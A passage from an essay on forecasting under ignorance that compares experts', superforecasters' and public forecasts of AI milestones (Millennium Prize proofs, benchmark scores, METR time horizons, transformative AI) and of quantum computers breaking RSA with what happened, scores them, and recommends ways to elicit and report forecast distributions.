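The median superforecaster also said 20% for 2030. The first row accounts for a rule Mayland found in the Clay Institute's conditions. The institute accepts a solution only if it was published at least two years earlier, so a proof would have to appear by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030.

The experts' answers look like a sensible response to ignorance. They answered 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040, as they would have if they assumed a constant hazard rate for the first AI-assisted solution, with a median of ten years, and added two years for the institute's rule. If they ignored the rule, their answers imply a hazard rate that rises after 2030, which would also be reasonable if they expected AI to keep improving. Their figures are higher than the historical rate, even though that rate includes solutions found without AI.

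The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports wide disagreement among the experts. A quarter gave a probability of at least 81% for 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Across all the questions in LEAP's first three waves, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. So at least some of the experts behind the wide spread were themselves unsure of the date.

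Mayland gave 2027 only 2% because the two-year rule meant that somebody would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. His main reason for going above the panel was a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at the beginning of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. He also noted that the problems had been open for about a hundred years on average and require deep thought over very long periods, but he warned himself against assuming that problems people find hard must be hard for AI too. He didn't list "nobody knows how to solve these problems" among his reasons.

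He suspected that other panellists gave lower figures because they hadn't seen Hassabis's statement or because they gave more weight to the institute's rules. If so, those who hadn't seen the statement did give later dates because they knew less, but they are hard to criticise for it. Someone who hasn't heard that a company claims to be close should give a lower chance of early success than someone who has heard the claim and finds it credible.

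Forecasters on Metaculus made similar predictions. In *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the median forecast from 17 people was December 2035 for an AI solving one of the problems by itself and having the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. They gave a 26.5% chance before 2030 and a 7.3% chance after 2070, with an upper quartile of August 2045. The forecast is wide and right-skewed, with substantial probability in the near years, though 17 people are too few to represent any wider group.

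In November 2025, the page for isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) also listed Metaculus medians for when individual problems would be solved: 2052 for the Yang–Mills problem in physics, December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis, and 2072 for P versus NP, a question about which problems computers can solve quickly. The median for the next problem to be solved was much earlier, at September 2031.

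Forecasters can put every problem decades away and still expect one of them to be solved much sooner, without contradicting themselves. Suppose six independent problems each have a constant hazard rate and a median solution date 35 years away. The chance that all six are still open after t years is 2^(−6t/35), which falls to one half after 5.8 years. A reader who sees only the separate medians could easily conclude that none of the problems will be solved soon.

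### The proofs of 2026

On 8 September 2026, 51 weeks after LEAP's survey ended, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds from a smooth start. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows.

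On 28 August, OpenAI had begun training the model that found the proof. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. When a group of about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, they moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, took another 17 hours.

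A promising approach to the Navier–Stokes problem already existed, but few people had taken it up. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had seen how they might use the outside force to break the equations. Most experts considered the force inconsequential and usually left it out when writing down the problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been pursuing the idea for about a year with the help of AI, and in August they used it to solve a version of the simpler problem without viscosity. An expert who said in 2025 that nobody knew how to attack Navier–Stokes would have been describing what most experts knew, but the date of a solution depended on what a few people were trying.

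Alpöge then proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and released the proof, 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November 2026. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written programs had checked the proof itself.

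Only three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude, when asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, failed but improved on a related result. The failure looked much like all the others since the hypothesis was posed in 1859, and a forecaster could reasonably have read the report as a sign of progress or as a sign that the main problem was out of reach.

The historical rate stopped being a reliable guide at this point. At 1 in 170 per year for each of six independent problems, the chance of two or more solutions in one year is about 1 in 2,000. The rate probably failed because the problems weren't independent, since a better AI raises the chance of solving each of them. The old record of conjectures contained no such change, so someone relying on it alone would have been too confident that the next few years would be like the last century.

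### Scoring the forecasts

The formal questions had not resolved by early December 2026. Because of the Clay Institute's two-year wait, LEAP's 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". The Metaculus question requires a journal publication and an AI "operating independently", and OpenAI's staff had guided their agents. But AI first substantially helped to solve one of the problems about a year after the LEAP survey, far earlier than the median of ten years.

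As with Fermi's 10%, this doesn't refute the experts' 20%. A *scoring rule* turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty, which lets us compare forecasters without calling any of them simply right or wrong. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score used here is the number of times you have to halve 100% to get the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better for both.

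If LEAP's 2030 question resolves as "yes", Mayland's forecast of 40% will have a Brier score of 0.36 and a logarithmic score of 1.3. The median expert's forecast of 20% will score 0.64 and 2.3, and a forecast of 1% would score 0.98 and 6.6.

The width of a forecast matters more than it appears from these figures. Two forecasts made in September 2025 could have the same median, ten years away, but different widths. The wide one uses a constant hazard rate, while the narrow one is lognormal and as precise as a typical RAND panellist in 1964, whose date for 90% probability was 1.8 times as far away as the date for 50%.

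| | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first solution comes in year one | 6.7% | 1 in 4 million |
| Logarithmic score if it does | 3.9 | 21.9 |
| Chance that it comes in year ten | 3.6% | 9.1% |
| Logarithmic score if it does | 4.8 | 3.5 |

The narrow forecaster would have scored slightly better if the solution had come when both expected it, but scored far worse because it came in the first year. The Brier score would hardly separate the two. For the yes-or-no question of whether a solution would come in year one, it gives 0.87 to the wide forecast and 1.00 to the narrow one, because it barely distinguishes a very small probability from a tiny one. The logarithmic score is better for detecting forecasts that wrongly deny something could happen soon.

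The wide forecast still looks somewhat late, since it gave only a 6.7% chance to what happened. The Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis looks worse, because a median of December 2059 implies a chance of only about 2% for the year after the forecast, assuming a constant hazard rate. At most 21 people made that forecast, and the page didn't show how widely their dates were spread, so we can't say whether they had ruled out an early proof or merely thought it unlikely. The two early results also aren't separate evidence of a bias toward late dates, because underestimating how fast AI was improving would have pushed both forecasts later.

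Hassabis came much closer. A year and a half from the beginning of 2025 was the middle of 2026, and a few months after that another company, OpenAI, solved Navier–Stokes, the problem that press reports had suggested he meant. He had access to work inside his own company that most panellists couldn't see. But people who run AI companies also have reasons to announce that success is near, and in 2025 an outsider couldn't easily tell whether he was sharing what he knew or promoting his company.

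## AI milestones whose dates have come due

Computers beat top players at the board game Go earlier than some people had forecast. In July 1997, two months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the New York Times quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton who played Go, as saying it might take a hundred years, "maybe even longer", before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, whose program had just beaten a professional who gave it a four-stone head start, told Wired that winning without a head start might take ten years. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

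Hut estimated a hundred years, but it took less than nineteen, and Coulom estimated ten, but it took less than two. If both men meant their figures as medians and assumed a constant hazard rate, each gave about a 12% chance of success coming as early as it did. Their estimates were too long, but they didn't necessarily rule out early success.

When Hut made his prediction in 1997, programmers knew that Deep Blue's way of searching through moves wouldn't work for Go, which has far more possible moves, and nobody knew what would. By 2014 Coulom knew a large part of the answer, because he had helped to develop Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible games that follow from it. He didn't yet know the rest, which was to combine tree search with neural networks that pick out promising moves and judge positions, as AlphaGo later did. In December 2014 two research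 groups published networks that predicted experts' moves well, so anyone who still said "ten years" in 2015 had missed a strong hint.

People repeat these remarks because they were wrong, and forecasts look better in a larger sample. Grace's 2016 survey asked AI researchers about 32 milestones. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared their answers with the state of AI in 2023 and judged that overall the researchers had got the pace "just right".

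### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022. They argued in teams, wrote out their reasons, and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances that the two groups had assigned to what happened in AI:

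| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The four outcomes aren't independent, because better language models raised the scores on all of them.

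The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise of the four and the hardest to forecast from a trend, because AI had hardly any record at the contest in 2022. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the superforecasters' 2.3% chance over about three years implies a median roughly 90 years away. They almost certainly didn't expect a gold medal to take that long, so their forecast was probably too narrow as well as too late. The experts' 8.6% implies a median about 23 years away, which they could well have believed.

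The superforecasters' forecast for "advanced AI" was also narrow. The question required a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews, and learn a difficult video game in 100 hours of play. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. They therefore gave about a 5% chance of such a system by 2035, whereas a constant hazard rate with the same median would give about 20%. The nine AI experts who answered gave a median of 2046 and an interval from 2029 to 2100.

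Forecasters who expected a long wait argued that larger models might stop improving without new breakthroughs, and that unforeseen obstacles might appear. Unforeseen obstacles are a good reason for a long tail of late dates, but they don't explain why the chance of advanced AI by 2035 should be so low. Some forecasters also objected that people impressed by recent progress gave too much weight to the last few years. Discussion didn't bring the AI experts closer together. Hadshar notes that their median dates for advanced AI became 35% more spread out during the tournament, while the superforecasters' became 38% less spread out.

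In the same tournament, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, which suggests that they don't have a general habit of giving late dates. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Perhaps the forecasters expected every technology to advance at a moderate pace, and so underestimated AI and overestimated climate technology. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, though the algorithm did well partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

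### Two LEAP forecasts

The LEAP panel, whose forecasts for AGI and the Millennium Prize Problems appeared earlier, has made the same kind of mistake more recently. In November and December 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*.

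A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that this set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question also counts the best score by any model, so a lucky run can raise the result. But luck looks like a poor explanation now that the best score has risen further. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro as 53% by the end of 2025. If that refers to the same hard set, a model had solved eight of the 15 problems five years before the median expert expected a model to solve five.

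LEAP's other forecast was about a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 80% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete 80% of the time. The tasks are mostly in software. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

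The experts' median forecast implies that the time horizon would double about every seven months, which was roughly the long-run pace from 2019 to 2025. The recent pace had been much faster. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports that the best 80% horizon in late 2025 was 32 minutes, so the record had nearly tripled in the five months before the survey. The experts seem to have expected progress to slow to its long-run pace.

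*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon kept that pace after May, it passed eight hours in about October 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in LEAP expected eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. The 80% horizon may have grown more slowly, since Todd still thought in late October that it was on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. Even six hours would be nearly twice the panel's forecast.

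None of these measurements is precise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. By May, METR had also warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But errors of that size can't explain why the record doubled within three weeks of the panel's first forecasts.

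Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, gives an example of an overcorrection. In January 2026 she forecast the best 50% time horizon AI models would reach by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but recent progress had been faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. A month later a new model reached about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours by December.

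In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. The new tasks make the comparison rough, but so far Cotra's January forecast looks better than her February correction, which relied heavily on one measurement with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Two reviews that disagree

Forecasters with an interest in AI did better on questions about 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts*, by Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its organisers recruited respondents mainly through X and a newsletter on AI. Half of the respondents expected HLMI, machines better and cheaper than people at every task, by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

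| Test | Score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. The largest error was on Cybench, partly because the organisers told respondents that the best score was 35% when a US government institute had already measured 45%. Timing helped the FrontierMath forecast, because OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported score of about 24%, while the survey was open. Before the announcement, the median respondent had expected a lower score than that for the end of 2025.

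Epoch AI also split the respondents by when they expected HLMI. Those who expected it by 2030 forecast higher test scores for the next year, but the two groups were about equally accurate. People with longer timelines did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. One reason may be that some people expect test scores to rise quickly but don't think high scores bring HLMI much closer. The comparison is little evidence about people who expect to wait fifty years, because 90% of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040.

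Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the LEAP panel, judged forecasters more harshly in October 2026. He compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. He suggests that when a company leader promised a result in six months, people should have expected it in six to eighteen.

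The reviews disagree partly because they cover different people. Epoch AI says its respondents were probably more optimistic about near-term AI than almost anyone else, while Todd looked at several groups, including the public. For example, in August 2025, more than half a year after the survey closed, Todd forecast a top FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, and most LEAP members were less optimistic. Epoch AI's respondents had expected 40% by the end of 2025, and they were right. By September 2026 the top score was 94%.

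Todd says he underestimated AI progress because of two mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he didn't know whether that would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on these tests it tends to take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

He also reports that three of his five formal forecasts had outcomes inside his intervals and two had outcomes outside, both because he had predicted slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about a quarter of the time. Some of the three successes also depend on results that weren't final when he wrote. His record therefore shows that some of his medians were too low, but it is too short to show that his intervals were too narrow.

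Both reviews found that people had underestimated AI companies' revenue. The 2025 survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But the same respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the figure was about 0.6%. According to Todd, most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by 2026.

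The people who expected the fastest progress mostly gave dates that were too early. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), reports that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At those rates, a development that the scenario placed a year away would take 16 to 18 months.

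Public predictions did worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only the Olympiad gold medal came true on time. The four misses included Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which were likely to be overconfident.

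### Trends and unknowns

Most of these late forecasts aren't good evidence that ignorance of a method pushes dates later. The LEAP panellists who forecast time horizons knew the current and earlier records, and extending the series required no new idea. Their median was late because they expected a fast trend to slow down, a mistake someone can make even while knowing exactly how the next model will improve.

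Forecasting itself is a less clear-cut case. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. LEAP members forecast when AI would beat superforecasters' results on ForecastBench, a test that uses real events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the medians as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Superforecasters knew the most about the skill and gave the earliest date, although on the tournament's AI questions superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts did.

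*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. In May, however, Metaculus still ranked its professional forecasters ahead of AI on its own questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Cowen's forecast looks much better than Silver's on ForecastBench, but the Metaculus result leaves room for doubt. Silver may have chosen his dates because he didn't see how a language model could acquire good judgement, or because he knew how hard forecasting is for people.

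Solving a major open problem in mathematics is the milestone that best combines a late forecast with the lack of a known method. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve such a problem, for example a Millennium Prize Problem, and Todd gives their median as about 2054. OpenAI's proof came 21 months later. A constant hazard rate with that median would imply about a 4% chance of a proof that early. The researchers' median was therefore very late, but without their answers for the early years, we can't tell how many had ruled out a proof by 2026.

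## How to ask for and report a forecast made in ignorance

When an expert names a single year, readers can't tell how likely she thinks the earlier years are. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, proposes that people instead give a probability distribution over many years for the arrival of transformative AI. He argues that nobody should hold a narrow forecast while so many well-informed people disagree, and notes that people known for "short" or "long" timelines often have very wide forecasts themselves.

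### What "four years" hides

Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known people to expect advanced AI early. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had its peak in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of such an AI by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord split the forecast by US presidential term:

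| Period | Chance that the AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Rest of the current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

The median was four years away, and Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" takes it to mean between three and five. Those years all fall within the next presidential term, so by Kokotajlo's own forecast, that range has at least a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord imagines a policymaker who understands the whole curve and replies that Kokotajlo apparently has no idea, since the AI could come next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord admits that "no idea" leaves out some of what Kokotajlo knows, but thinks it is a much better summary than "four years".

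Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Pure ignorance with the same median would give an 80% interval from 16 months to 108 years. So he claims to know a little about the next few years and almost nothing about how late it might arrive.

Forecasts given as single years can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. One person says AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says it will more likely take ten to twenty. Ord points out that both statements are true of his own forecast.

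One reader, the AI researcher who gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years, accepted that forecasts should be wide but thought most people should still aim their work at early dates. The researcher argued that an early arrival would be more dangerous, that people can plan for it more easily because less will have changed, and that work aimed at early dates usually helps if AI comes late too. Ord wants governments and academics to hedge more against an early date, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may be overdoing it. He says a book takes about five years to have any effect, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then. They disagree about how to use a forecast, but both need more than its median to make their arguments.

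Others complained that Ord's milestone was vague. His three examples are AI that could take over if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. A commenter thought these could happen years apart and would need three separate forecasts. Ord replied that precise definitions cause problems too. If the question is when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, forecasters get stuck on the last 1%, and someone still has to work out how that date relates to the danger.

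The most practical objection was that most people don't think in distributions. One reader had told friends "between 2030 and 2040", and they found it uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That is clear but leaves out the long tail of late dates. Another reader proposed giving the median and the two quartiles, since American colleges publish applicants' test scores in a similar way. Nobody in the discussion had tested which version people understand.

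### Forecasts go out of date

A report should also print the day on which the expert made the forecast. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecasts of when AI companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give these medians:

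| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both medians shifted earlier by about two years in roughly seven months. The group changed its forecasts again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They now expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, roughly the milestone in Ord's example, arrives before 2028. Their main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, from which they calculate that AI now makes AI progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive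 model.

METR's estimate is rough, so the group may have overreacted. But if the estimate is right, even forecasters who publish full distributions and update them every few months were too sure about the near future. Reporting a distribution helps readers see such a mistake but doesn't prevent it.

### A survey that asks for probabilities

The Global Risk Institute, which studies risks to the financial industry, has used fixed-years questions since 2019 to ask experts when quantum computers will break current encryption. For its *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024), experts estimated how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer within the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years that can factorise a 2048-bit number in less than 24 hours. Such a machine would break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption method.

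The experts choose one of seven bands for each period. The bands are unequal because someone managing a serious risk cares more about whether it is below 1% or a few per cent than about whether it is 28% or 33%. To get an average, the organisers first give each expert the lowest probability in the chosen band, then the highest. These are the ten-year answers from the 32 experts in 2024:

| Answer | Experts | Lowest value | Highest value |
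|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 4 | 0% | 1% |
| Below 5% | 11 | 1% | 5% |
| Below 30% | 7 | 5% | 30% |
| About 50% | 5 | 30% | 70% |
| Above 70% | 3 | 70% | 95% |
| Above 95% | 2 | 95% | 99% |
| Above 99% | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Average | | 19% | 34% |

The published range of 19% to 34% therefore reflects how rough the bands are and doesn't measure disagreement among the experts. Nearly half of them answered below 5%, while the answers of the five most confident account for two-thirds of the lower average.

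The latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, reports an average probability from 26 experts of 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen. The experts didn't have to name a median date, but readers can work one out. The average reaches 50% just after ten years if we use the highest values and just before fifteen if we use the lowest.

This format makes it hard for experts to avoid addressing the near years, but it loses some information. The middle band runs from 30% to 70%, so an expert could more than double her estimate without changing her answer. The form also combines "never" with "more than 30 years". One expert refused to go above 50% for any period. He expected that in 20 to 25 years people would either have built the machine or have understood what prevents it. Averaging the answers hides the difference between him and someone who is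 sure the machine is coming but thinks it may take 40 years.

Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?*, objects that with so few experts, two or three people changing bands can change the average strikingly. But two or three changes are too few to explain the latest rise in the upper average, from 34% to 49%. Moving one of 26 experts from "below 30%" to "about 50%" adds only 1.5 points, so the rise would take about ten such moves. A change in who answered could still explain part of it.

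His other objection, that an annual survey can be out of date before anyone reads it, is harder to answer. The experts had been working from an estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take just under a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Soon after the survey closed, new research suggested that it might take fewer than 100,000.

### Questions to put to an expert

An interviewer should ask for the near-term probability before asking for a date. Someone who has said "fifty years" may pick a low chance for the next ten to stay consistent. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suspected a similar effect in Grace's 2016 survey, where people predicted when four jobs would be automated, then when all occupations would be. They may have put each answer later than the last. Nobody has tested that explanation, or whether asking for the probability first gives better forecasts. Some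 people say 50% when they have no idea, so the interviewer should ask anyone who gives that answer whether they really think the two outcomes are equally likely.

The expert should next give the years by which the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Both formats are needed because the effect of format is well tested, and AI researchers' dates for HLMI depended heavily on it. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so a survey should give each one to a random half of its respondents and report both medians. With a single expert, the interviewer can ask both questions and point out any contradiction. If the expert gives a 5% chance by 2036 but names 2031 as her 10% date, she has to change one of those answers.

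Interviewers should ask for the probability of "never" separately. The quantum expert who stopped at 50% has no 90% date, so he would have to invent one if a form required it. Interviewers should also ask what an expert means by "never", since she may think the thing is impossible, expect governments to ban it, or just mean that it won't happen in her lifetime. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and readers who miss that condition will misunderstand them. No experiment shows that asking about "never" separately makes the other answers more accurate, but nobody can calculate the overall median correctly without that probability.

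The interviewer should then ask what is missing and how the expert would know that success was close. The absence of a sign gives her a reason to lower her near-term probability only if she knows what sign to look for. The interviewer should also ask how much warning the sign would give. Yudkowsky complains that the signs AI researchers have published include seeing for themselves how to build AGI with current tools, which would leave little time to prepare.

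Experts can answer questions like these. The 2024 quantum survey asked which experiment would convincingly show that the machine was feasible, and when somebody would do it. For one type of machine, Nicolas Menicucci, a physicist at RMIT University, named an experiment with error rates below 1% and connections between at least three separate cooling units, though he admitted making up the exact numbers. It is less clear that the answers improve forecasts. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people who thought an unknown method might be needed for HLMI gave much the same dates as everyone else.

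### The two-year question

An interviewer can also ask experts, as Yudkowsky asked the conference panel, to name the least impressive feat that surely nobody can achieve in the next two years. Demis Hassabis was in the room, so the panellists knew that if they named something too easy, DeepMind might do it.

The Winograd prediction shows that the question can produce forecasts that are testable much sooner than a prediction about AGI in fifty years. A few months after the panel, researchers made a surprising advance on the test, but Yudkowsky found no result above about 70%, short of the 80% that would have proved the panellist wrong. The prediction had therefore survived its first serious challenge by the time he published his essay.

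Sending the question in advance would meet Mowshowitz's objection that panellists need time to search for the *least* impressive feat. Replacing "very confident" with a number such as 95% also helps. If twenty experts each name one feat that they are 95% sure won't happen, about one of the feats should happen anyway. If the feats are independent, the chance that five or more happen is about 1 in 400, so five would be a strong sign that the experts were too confident. But a single advance in AI can make several feats possible at once, and then five successes would be weaker evidence.

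A reader who helped run surveys of machine-learning researchers suggested adding this question to them. There is no evidence yet that people who answer it well are better at predicting distant dates. Epoch AI's review found that respondents who expected HLMI early and those who expected it later were about equally good at forecasting the next year's test scores, which is some reason to doubt it. The question may only show whether an expert has thought about the near future at all.

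### Comparing the answers with ignorance

Once the expert has given her probabilities, the interviewer can compare them with an ignorance prior. The quantum survey makes a good example. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factorise large numbers quickly, so by 2024 people had gone 30 years without building one that could break RSA-2048. The last column gives t/(t + T) with T = 30:

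| Years after 2024 | Experts' average, lowest to highest | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% to 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 19% to 34% | 25% |
| 15 | 39% to 62% | 33% |
| 20 | 60% to 82% | 40% |
| 30 | 77% to 92% | 50% |

On average, the experts thought the machine was less likely to arrive in the first five years than a forecast made in ignorance would imply, and much more likely to arrive after fifteen. They were claiming to know both that it would arrive and that it would not arrive soon, and an interviewer can ask what they based each claim on.

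Many of them had an answer for the early years. Eighteen of the 32 put the chance within five years below 1%, and one called it "exactly zero" because existing machines were so far from what the task requires. This expert knew of an obstacle but added that progress could speed up very suddenly, which is hard to reconcile with exactly zero. Another found the chance very difficult to estimate because so few engineering projects have overcome problems this hard. An expert that unsure should stay closer to the last column.

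No study shows that moving an expert's forecast toward an ignorance prior would improve it. Comparing the two only shows which of her numbers she needs to justify.

### Showing each expert's curve

A survey should print individual forecasts beside the average. Lifland and colleagues did this in August 2026 for the AI that companies would keep in preference to their software engineers:

| | 10% | 50% | 90% | Wait for 90%, as a multiple of the wait for 50% |
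|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 2.9 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 10 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 13 |

Their 10% dates are five months apart, their medians about two years, and their 90% dates about forty years. They mostly disagree about how long the wait could be if the AI doesn't come soon. Kokotajlo claims to know a lot about that, while the other two have late tails at least as long as pure ignorance would give. The case for printing the individual curves is that an average curve would hide all of this, because there is no evidence that ordinary readers understand a page of curves better than one line.

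### Rewriting "fifty years, we have no idea how"

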